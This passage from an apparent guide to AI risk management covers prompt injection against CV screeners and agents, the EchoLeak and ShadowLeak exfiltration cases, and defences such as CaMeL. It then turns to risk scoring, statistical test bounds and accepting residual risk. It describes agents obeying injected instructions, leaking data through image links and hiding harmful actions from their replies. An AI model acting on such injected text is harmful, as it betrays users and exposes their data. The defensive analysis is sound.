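CEN-CENELEC distinguish two forms of this attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system instructions during the interaction, as an applicant might in a chat with an interview bot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document, web page or email. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account or any contact with the user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to put text where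 the system will read it.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives the provider's system prompt, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give more weight to some parts than to others. But this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can find text that overrides it.

Databases had a similar problem. If someone typed a database command into a name field, badly written software would run it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and values separately, so that the database treats whatever is in the name field as a name. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that developers can't clean up free text as strictly as structured input.

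It is also not always clear which text the model should obey. If a manager asks a model to deal with the requests in an email, the model has to follow instructions in the email. A model that ignored all instructions in documents would be safer but could not do this task. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

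### Hidden text in CVs

Suppose a provider sells a system that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 80. An applicant adds a line of white text, invisible to the recruiter, instructing the model to give a high score. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that hiring is unusual because the person under evaluation supplies the input.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills. CEN-CENELEC's definition of prompt injection requires instructions, so fewer than about 200 of the CVs would meet it. The others are closer to evasion. Both kinds may help the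 applicant, and a filter that looks only for instructions will miss most of the hidden text.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for prompt injections hidden in CVs. The first looks for tiny or nearly invisible text, then asks a language model whether someone hid it on purpose. The second gives a model an image of each page along with the extracted text and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. General-purpose injection detectors did less well because a CV is long and the hidden part is short.

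A provider could also extract the text from an image of the page, so that the screening model reads roughly what a recruiter would see. This does not stop an applicant who writes the instruction in plain view. Automatically rejecting every CV with hidden text would be a mistake, since some hidden text is left over from templates or file conversion. A person should review these CVs, especially because the language model in the first detector reads the suspicious text and could also be manipulated by it.

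*ResumeShield* counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. This is the right measure for a high-risk system. Raising a score from 40 to 55 doesn't change the outcome, but raising it from 78 to 82 gets the applicant an interview, possibly in place of someone who was honest.

### How tools increase the damage

The possible harm from an injection depends on what the system can do:

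| The system can also | What hidden text in a CV might cause |
|---|---|
| Do nothing beyond scoring one CV at a time | The applicant gets an undeserved interview |
| Compare all CVs for a vacancy | Rivals' scores fall |
| Search personnel files | Private data about employees appears in the recruiter's report |
| Send emails | The system sends that data to the applicant |
| Change the applicant database | The system rejects or deletes other applicants |

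*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are more exposed than chatbots because they retrieve text from many sources, chain tool calls and act with less oversight. One attack can also reach many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

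The user may not notice a successful prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which most scenarios required the attacker to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. A recruiter who reads only the reply will therefore miss some attacks, so the system should log every tool call with its recipient and contents.

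### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could steal a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the user's emails and files. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in the email. It put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

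Copilot could not send emails by itself, so a list of its official tools would not have revealed this route. The researchers also got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites by combining a gap in each.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and that customers did not have to do anything. Nobody found evidence that criminals had used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. A risk file that quotes such a score should therefore name the organisation that assigned it.

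The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request to the attacker's website came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the victim's browser or their company's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A provider whose agent runs on a supplier's servers may be unable to investigate such an attack without access to the supplier's logs.

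### Training and filtering

Some defences make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, used its injections to train GPT-5.6, and continued this approach with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the defence rate against indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so successful attacks fell from 377 to 21 per 10,000 queries. But GPT-Red was involved in both the training and this test, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

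Filters inspect text before the model acts on it, or inspect the action it proposes. Anthropic does both in Claude Code, its programming agent, so an attack has to get past two separate checks. Spotlighting, another technique, marks or encodes outside text to help the model recognise it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences.

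The benefit of such safeguards varies widely. VentureBeat reports that they reduced the success rate per attempt of attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. It also reports that attackers given 200 attempts against the earlier Opus 4.6, which operated a graphical interface, succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Limiting what a successful injection can do

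Other defences assume that some injections will work. The simplest is least privilege, giving the system only the access its task requires. The CV screener needs one CV and one job description at a time. If ordinary software sends the invitations from a fixed template, the model does not need access to email. Blocking images from outside addresses in the screener's reports would also close the kind of route that EchoLeak used.

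The provider can also require a person to approve consequential actions, such as rejecting an applicant or sending data outside the company. The approver needs to see the real recipient and the full message, because a model following injected instructions may write a misleading summary. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, so the provider should require approval only rarely.

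A stricter approach is to ensure that untrusted text never reaches the part of the system that decides what to do. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL both track where information comes from and restrict where it can go.

### How CaMeL works

Researchers published CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is the software that runs a program. Suppose a recruiter asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on the messaging service Slack:

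1. The *privileged model* sees only the recruiter's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the applicants' data, has the other model summarise it and sends the summary to Julie.
2. The interpreter fetches the data and stores it as a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but never sees what is in it.
3. The *quarantined model* reads the data and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
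4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the provider's rules, for example that applicants' data may go only to the personnel department.

If one applicant's file contains an instruction to email everyone's data to an outsider, the attack fails because the program has no step that sends an email. The rules in the last step cover the case where the program does send an email and the injected text tries to change its recipient or contents. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls the first a control-flow attack and the second a data-flow attack.

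CaMeL does not protect the CV score. The quarantined model has to read the CV to score it, so hidden text can still cause it to award 95 points. If the program invites everyone who scores above 80, it will invite this applicant without any change to its normal steps. CaMeL therefore protects the other applicants' data much better than it protects the fairness of the decision. The provider still needs the page-image check and a human reviewer for the score.

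Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
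| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A model can have a low rate in the first column without being resistant. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect the choice of attacks, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

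Every attack that beat CaMeL in the second set-up exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration with job applicants, the main agent copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction hidden in the applicant data, and emailed the data to an outsider. This happened even though each agent had CaMeL. The multi-agent version solves this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

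Systems protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks. On a benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The multi-agent version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. This is partly because the privileged model must write its program before the data has been read, so developers have to document the exact format that every tool returns.

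That is a serious drawback for an agent with many different tasks. But a CV screener follows the same few steps every time, so its developers could write the program themselves and do without the privileged model.

### Attack rates in 2026

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so real attackers would probably need more attempts.

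The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives these results, where the number of attempts is the attack budget:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | – | – | 9.2% |
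| Most other models | – | – | 24–53% |

If attempts were independent, an attack with success rate p would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an attack success rate of 0.6% for one attempt against Fable 5 would rise to 8.6% for 15 attempts, somewhat more than the measured 6.5%. The difference is much larger for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface. Its rate for one attempt was 17.8%, so at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%. This is presumably because nearly every attack fails on some tasks, while attacks on others succeed quickly. A provider should therefore measure the rate for a realistic number of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

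An applicant may submit only one CV but, as with adversarial examples, can try out attacks on a public model first. Hiding which model the screener uses offers limited protection, because the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

The rate also varies by type of task. With 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. These tests count harmful actions such as leaking data or making payments. They don't measure how often hidden text changes a CV's score, so a provider can't use these figures in its file as the risk for the screener.

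Changes to a benchmark can also affect results. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in The Decoder's report on the model's release and 4.8% in the September card, which used nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the model had become weaker. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

### Building on another company's model

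Most providers build on a supplier's general-purpose large language model, one that can perform many different tasks, and access it through the supplier's servers. The provider remains responsible for the whole high-risk system, but cannot inspect the model's training data and may not control when the model changes.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. The minimum contents in Annex XII do not include prompt-injection tests, so the provider has to ask for them, ideally in the written agreement under Article 25. A useful request covers:

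- the exact model version, and how much notice the supplier gives before it changes or withdraws that version
- attack rates for each type of task, with the number of attempts and whether the attackers adapted to the defences
- the safeguards that were active in those tests, and whether customers' own systems get them too
- any circumstances in which a different model answers
- the logs that the supplier keeps and will share after an attack

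In 23% of the benchmark runs for Fable 5.1, a safety filter passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This did not raise the attack rate, but the older model may score CVs differently, so the screener's log should record which model answered. Anthropic runs its injection checks across many of its own products, but a provider that sends requests directly to the model should not assume that it gets the same protection.

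Suppliers also report results differently. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave a robustness score for GPT-5.5 (higher is better), while Anthropic gives attack rates (lower is better). OpenAI has since retired two of its older injection tests because recent models do too well on them. OpenAI also corrected some health results in the GPT-6 Astra card after finding a mistake in the set-up, so the file should give the card's date as well as its title.

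The provider should test the complete system before release, even if the supplier's system card is good, because the supplier has not seen the provider's system prompt, documents or tools. It should repeat the tests whenever the model, its settings, the system prompt or the available tools change.

The effect of changing a model or its settings is hard to predict. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2 resisted more attacks with its reasoning mode on, whereas the protected browser agent on Opus 4.8 did slightly better with it off. Some attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded, so one failed attempt does not show that an update has solved a problem.

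For the CV screener, the record might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | CV screener 3.4; exact model version, settings and system prompt on file |
| Access | One CV and one job description at a time; no email, other files or database changes |
| Assumed attacker | An applicant who has practised on the same model but has not seen the system prompt |
| Test | 400 CVs that score just below 80, each with and without added text; five runs each |
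| Threshold, set beforehand | Added text lifts at most 1% of CVs above 80 |
| Results | Hidden text 0.5%; visible instructions 3%, which fails |
| Action | A recruiter reads every CV that contains instructions to the model and scores it by hand |
| Supplier's evidence | System card of September 2026; no figures on altered scores |
| If the model is unavailable | The screener stops and recruiters read the CVs; it does not switch to another model |
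| Update offered in November | All tests repeated; visible instructions fall to 2%, but 14 of the 400 unaltered CVs now score above 80 |
| Decision on the update | Keep the old version until the provider knows why the 14 scores changed |
| Not tested | CVs in languages other than English |

The November update makes the screener harder to manipulate but also changes the results of honest applicants. Before accepting the update, the provider has to find out whether it favours a particular group. The supplier may withdraw the old version, so the agreed notice period should be long enough for the provider to repeat all the tests.

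## Scoring risks and deciding which are acceptable

The loan firm now has a list of threats and test results, but not enough staff to work on everything at once. It has to decide which risks to deal with first and which it can leave as they are. Most organisations start by giving each risk a score.

### The likelihood-by-severity matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. The assessor picks a level for each, multiplies the two numbers and reads off a colour, usually red for the highest products. The loan firm might use these levels:

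| Level | Chance of happening in a year | People wrongly refused if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 10 |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 1% | 10 to 99 |
| 3 | 1% to under 10% | 100 to 999 |
| 4 | 10% or more | 1,000 or more |

Before it checked uploads, the firm estimated that the broker's attack had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year and would cause 400 refusals. That gives a likelihood score of 4 and a harm score of 3, which multiply to 12 out of a possible 16.

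The method is quick but has serious defects. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 of them. One is that very different risks can get the same score. For example, a 1% chance of 10 refusals and a 9% chance of 90 refusals both score 6, although the first averages 0.1 refusals a year and the second 8.1.

Scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of 900 refusals scores 9 and averages 81 refusals a year, while a 10% chance of 100 refusals scores 12 and averages 10. Krisper repeats an example in which Anthony Cox, a critic of risk matrices, applies a US military standard. A vehicle that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week but gets a medium rating, while one that leaks 10 pounds once a week gets a high rating.

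These errors arise because the levels are only ranks, and multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. Raising severity from level 2 to level 3 adds as many points as raising it from 3 to 4, even though the first step might mean 450 more people affected and the second 4,500.

The result also looks more precise than it is. A four-by-four matrix can produce only nine different scores. If the firm thinks the chance of an attack is between 0.5% and 20%, that range covers three levels, but the assessor has to choose one, and the record doesn't show the uncertainty. Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks less accurately than random ordering would when severe events tend to be rare, which is plausible for attacks.

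Krisper wants to replace risk matrices with estimated ranges and a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values from the ranges and shows how often the harm exceeds a given amount. Krisper's research group is developing such a tool and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is right. The harder problem is that nobody may have a good range for a new attack.

A workable compromise is to show managers the matrix but rank the risks by the estimates behind it. An estimate such as "1% to 5% a year, 50 to 400 people" takes hardly longer to write than "3 × 3", and someone can check it a year later.

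### How FRAME calculates a score

Some researchers have tried to build scores specifically for attacks on machine learning. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a largely automated method that gives each attack a score out of 10. It works in five steps:

1. People who know the system answer 33 questions with one particular attacker in mind. Eleven ask how severe various effects would be, such as wrong outputs or leaked training data. Another 18 cover the attacker's access and knowledge and the system's protections, and the last four describe the model and its use. A language model first rewords the questions to suit the system. FRAME converts the answers on severity and access into numbers between 0 and 1.
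2. For each attack in its catalogue, FRAME multiplies the scores of all the conditions that matter for it. It takes the logarithm of this product and rescales it, so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. FRAME looks up the success rates of similar attacks in a database of published research. If it finds no exact match, it uses less similar attacks and gives them less weight.
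4. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood, L, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack. It combines the two as 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).
5. The final score is 10 × likelihood × impact, with a maximum of 10.

The systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed include one that scores product reviews so that a shopping site can show the best ones first. The attacker can post reviews. Suppose, using invented inputs, that an attack has a digital feasibility of 0.9, a success rate of 80% and no physical version. Its likelihood is 0.72. With an impact of 0.8, its risk score is 10 × 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 5.8.

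FRAME also sets some risk scores to zero. For instance, if a system shows users only its decisions, FRAME rules out attacks that need the system's exact output scores. This is sensible because it connects the threat list to what the attacker can see.

The multiplication in the second step is less convincing. An attack with three conditions, each rated 0.8, gets 0.51, while one with eight such conditions gets 0.17. Splitting one question into two would therefore lower the result without making the attacker's task any harder. The logarithm reduces this effect but does not remove it.

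A bigger problem is that the rescaling always gives the most feasible attack a score of 1, even if the system is very well protected. FRAME can therefore help a firm rank the threats to one system, but its scores cannot show whether that system is safe enough or safer than another.

The impact formula in the paper is wrong as printed. It multiplies together (1 − severity) for every effect of an attack:

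I = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Shapira and colleagues write that I rises with the number and severity of the effects, but this formula makes it fall. For two effects with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, it gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For two mild effects with severities of 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 0.72. The intended formula is probably

I = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

which gives 0.9 for the severe pair and 0.28 for the mild one. In the published results, the attacks that system owners considered most serious come out on top, so the software probably uses the second version. But a firm that programmed the method from the paper would give the most harmful attacks the lowest impact.

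### The test on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. Besides the review scorer, these were a malware filter for email, a controller for mobile network traffic, a model that ranks product photographs, a controller for satellite beams, and a model that judges how relevant products are to a search. Developers and researchers who worked with each system answered the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the highest-ranked attacks were the most significant risks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning reviewed the results and rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 8 to 10 out of 10 for each system, with an average of 9.

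This is weak validation. The experts saw FRAME's ranking before they gave an opinion, so it may have influenced them. They also discussed each system and filled in one questionnaire together, so the average is based on six joint ratings and nobody can tell how much the three disagreed. The developers' agreement is partly circular, because FRAME's ranking reflected their own earlier answers about which effects were severe.

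The evaluation did not include attacks on the six systems, so "accuracy" means agreement with expert opinion. In a better test, experts would rank the threats before seeing the scores, and testers would compare FRAME with a simple matrix. Testers could then try some high-ranked and low-ranked attacks to see which work.

The success rates also need checking, because Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the database, so for a credit model, FRAME would often have to rely on publications that match it only loosely.

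### Scoring a defence twice

The review scorer also shows what happens when a provider adds a defence. Shapira and colleagues recalculated its scores for retraining with adversarial examples. The paper's printed ranking puts the first set of scores beside the wrong attack names, so these pairings follow its text:

| Attack on the review scorer | Score before | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
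| Evasion by repeatedly changing a review and watching its position | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion prepared on a substitute model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system down, guided by its response times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing it down, prepared on a substitute model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copying the model | 2.682 | 2.682 |

Shapira and colleagues calculated the new scores by multiplying the old ones by the attack's success rate against retrained models, which was 30%. But the old scores already include the success rate without retraining, so the calculation counts success twice. If a defence had no effect and an attack still worked 80% of the time, the attack's score would fall by a fifth.

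The correct method is to replace the old rate with the new one:

new score = old score × (new success rate / old success rate)

The paper does not give this attack's old success rate. If only digital attacks matter for online reviews, a score of 5.984 requires a success rate of at least 59.8%, because feasibility and impact cannot exceed 1. The correct new score is then between 1.8 and 3.0. If the old rate was below about 63%, evasion would still be the top risk after retraining, ahead of the attack that scores 2.849.

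A mistake like this matters most when a provider is deciding whether a residual risk is low enough, because it makes every defence look more effective than it is. The loan firm can avoid it by recording likelihood and harm separately before and after each measure, then recalculating the result from those figures.

### A score that starts from incidents

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,200 reported AI incidents instead of laboratory attacks, and sorts the weaknesses into 29 groups. Its score combines likelihood and impact, giving extra weight to severe outcomes, and then adjusts the result for context, governance, technical exposure, where the system is used and residual risk. A final layer uses simulation to show how much the score could vary.

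Unlike FRAME, CORTEX covers failures that involve no attacker, and its simulation shows uncertainty. However, each adjustment is another judgement that someone has to defend. A single composite score also makes it hard for an auditor to see whether a lower score reflects fewer expected victims or better documentation. The firm needs two numbers for its decision, how often harm occurs and how many people it affects, and these are easier to check when reported separately.

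### Laboratory success rates are not attack frequencies

In FRAME, likelihood means the chance that an attack works if someone tries it. A yearly risk also depends on how many people try:

successful attacks per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year and 200 of them include a digitally altered payslip. In the firm's tests of its payslip reader, at least one attack worked on 24% of payslips when the attacker knew the system completely, while an attacker who could only send queries succeeded 1% of the time. The 200 attempts could therefore produce 48 successes or 2, depending on how much the attackers know about the system.

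There is little evidence that real attackers use the methods researchers study most. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades.

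This evidence is incomplete because incident databases do not include successful attacks that nobody notices. The phishing samples were also limited to pages the detector had been uncertain about, so they leave out any page that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

Later work mostly supports the claim but adds little new data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for the lack of real cases, so it is not independent confirmation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had called "real-world", most of them from MITRE's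 ATLAS catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a realistic or even live system without malice, and it was unclear who would have a malicious reason to do so.

The absence of gradients (the slopes that show which change to an input would help an attacker most) is only mildly reassuring. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes, keep the most successful ones and repeat. A loan applicant can also search for the income cut-off by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, without knowing any machine learning.

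Assessors can better predict what attackers will do by considering the money, time and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values time might prefer the third-place method. Yet of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

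This reasoning reveals a threat to the payslip reader that the firm did not test. A fraudster is more likely to change the income in an image editor than to calculate tiny changes to thousands of pixels. The forged payslip would look genuine to a person, and the software would correctly read the false income. A complete ranking would put this threat above the pixel attack, even though no robustness test would detect it.

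Surveys of practitioners can help identify neglected threats. Appel reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. But surveys are a poor source of attack frequencies. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked people whether they had encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project. The answers show how many respondents noticed a problem, but not how many attacks took place in a year.

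Operational data is much better for estimating how often people try to manipulate a system, because laboratory tests can't measure this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found hidden text intended to influence screening in about 1% of real CVs. The lender can similarly use its own fraud records to estimate how often applicants submit forgeries, but the estimate will be a minimum because the records include only the forgeries that staff caught.

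Where there is no such data, the firm has to estimate, and it should record in the risk register that it has done so. A useful entry includes a range, the reason for it and the date. The range should also allow for a sudden rise in attempts, since one fraudster who finds a reliable trick can sell it to hundreds of others.

Assessors can still use tests with full access to see the worst case, and evidence about real attackers to judge what to expect in an ordinary year. Apruzzese and colleagues add that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

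### What a test without a successful attack proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

If an attack's true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large. With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a test of 300 attempts would have at least a 95% chance of producing a success.

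A few successes raise the bound:

| Successes in n attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

For example, the firm's letter summariser completed three of 1,000 training letters almost word for word. If the developers picked the 1,000 letters at random, the rate for all 8,000 could be as high as 0.78%, or about 62 letters.

The bound also helps with planning. To show that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, the firm needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. A week of work that produces thirty attempts without a success shows only that the rate is below about 10%.

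Testers can easily overcount independent attempts. Five random starts on each of 500 payslips count as at most 500 independent attempts, not 2,500, because a payslip that resists one start will probably resist the others. The count is lower if the payslips all come from the same few employers. Attempts are least independent when testers repeat one attack in different settings, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with their agent monitor.

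More importantly, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. Three hundred failed attempts by one attack program do not limit the success rate of a better program written next year. An adaptive attacker also searches for inputs that work instead of choosing them at random, and can reuse a successful one indefinitely. The register should therefore state which attacks the bound covers, for example "below 1% for query-only attacks on payslips from these 40 employers".

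Developers can also invalidate the bound by repeating a test until no attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds once in 300 attempts on average, about 37% of 300-attempt tests will record no success. The file has to include every run, even those before the last fix.

### Criteria for accepting a risk

The firm should set its acceptance criteria before it sees the results, just as it sets the thresholds for individual tests. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever risk happens to remain. For the loan model, the criteria might be:

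- No single threat causes more than 2 wrongful refusals a year on average, using the high end of the estimate.
- All threats together cause no more than 10.
- No single event leads to more than 100 wrongful refusals before monitoring detects it.
- The firm does not accept a known difference in refusals that amounts to unlawful discrimination, even if it affects few people.

The second criterion is necessary because small risks add up. Twenty threats that each cause 1.5 refusals a year would all pass the first criterion, but together they would cause 30. Article 9 likewise requires the provider to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system.

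The third criterion deals with rare disasters. A 0.02% annual chance of 5,000 refusals averages one refusal a year, so it would pass the first criterion. But the average would not be an adequate explanation if the 5,000 refusals happened.

All four concern applicants, and a good result on the lender's own losses cannot make up for a bad result on any of them.

### What "acceptable" means in Article 9

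The Act requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but sets no numerical limit. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets this phrase using the safety-engineering principle "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. If a risk is still unacceptable after the best available measures, the system should not go into use.

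Suppose the firm could train 30 loan models and combine their votes for €60,000 a year, and expects this to prevent one wrongful refusal every five years. On Teichmann's reading, it could probably decline and explain why, but it would have to make a €2,000 change that prevented ten such refusals a year.

Article 9 could be read more strictly, because the duty to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" does not mention cost. The voting scheme is feasible, so a strict authority could insist on it and treat acceptability as a further test for whatever risk remains. Teichmann points to other parts of the Act that call for appropriate and balanced measures, so an unlimited duty to spend is unlikely. But a provider that rejects a feasible design change only because of its price is taking a legal risk.

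Another difficulty is that the firm saves €60,000 while the harm falls on an applicant who never agreed to the trade. This is common in safety regulation too, but the harm there is usually injury or death, which engineers have long-established ways of weighing against costs. There is no agreed monetary value for an unfair refusal of credit. Teichmann accepts that the judgement is partly ethical and political, and thinks systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with a fundamental right. Comparing costs and benefits can therefore help a firm choose between measures, but it cannot justify every risk that is expensive to remove.

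Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels of risk over time. The draft standard prEN 18228 does not set them, so for now the provider, which profits from the system, also decides how much risk to other people is acceptable. This is a weakness in the law. A provider can reduce it by publishing its criteria, or by asking people similar to those affected to comment on them before release, for example through a debt-advice charity.

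The standard for acceptable risk will also change. Teichmann argues that residual risk has to shrink as defences improve, because the Act refers to the state of the art. If the firm accepts a weakness in 2027 because no defence exists, it can no longer give that reason once a practical defence is available.

### The decision and who signs it

In the poisoning tests, the loan model failed when two brokers together supplied 4% of the training data. Wrongful refusals in the target district rose by 5.1 percentage points, above the limit of 2. Because the firm set that limit itself, it has to look for a better design before it can consider accepting this result.

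One option is to lower each broker's share from 2% to 1%. Two brokers could then supply no more than 2%, a level at which the largest rise was 1.5 points. The remaining risk is that three or four brokers work together. If 250 applicants a month come from the district and monitoring takes four months to detect the attack, a rise of 5.1 points means about 50 wrongful refusals. With invented estimates, the decision might read:

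| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Three or four brokers secretly cooperate and supply up to 4% of the data |
| Harm if it happens | About 50 wrongful refusals in one district |
| Chance | 0.1% to 2% a year; an estimate by two staff members, with no known cases |
| Average harm | 0.05 to 1 refusal a year |
| Criteria | Meets the limits for one threat, for all threats together (7.5 at the high end) and for a single event |
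| Measures added | Broker limit lowered to 1%; accuracy falls from 94.0% to 93.8% |
| Measure rejected | Thirty voting models; €60,000 a year |
| Weakest assumption | Monitoring detects the attack within four months |
| Objection | The data engineer considers 2% too low, because eight brokers use the same software supplier |
| Accepted by | Managing director, on the advice of the head of compliance |
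| Valid until | 30 June 2028, for models with no more than 60 brokers |

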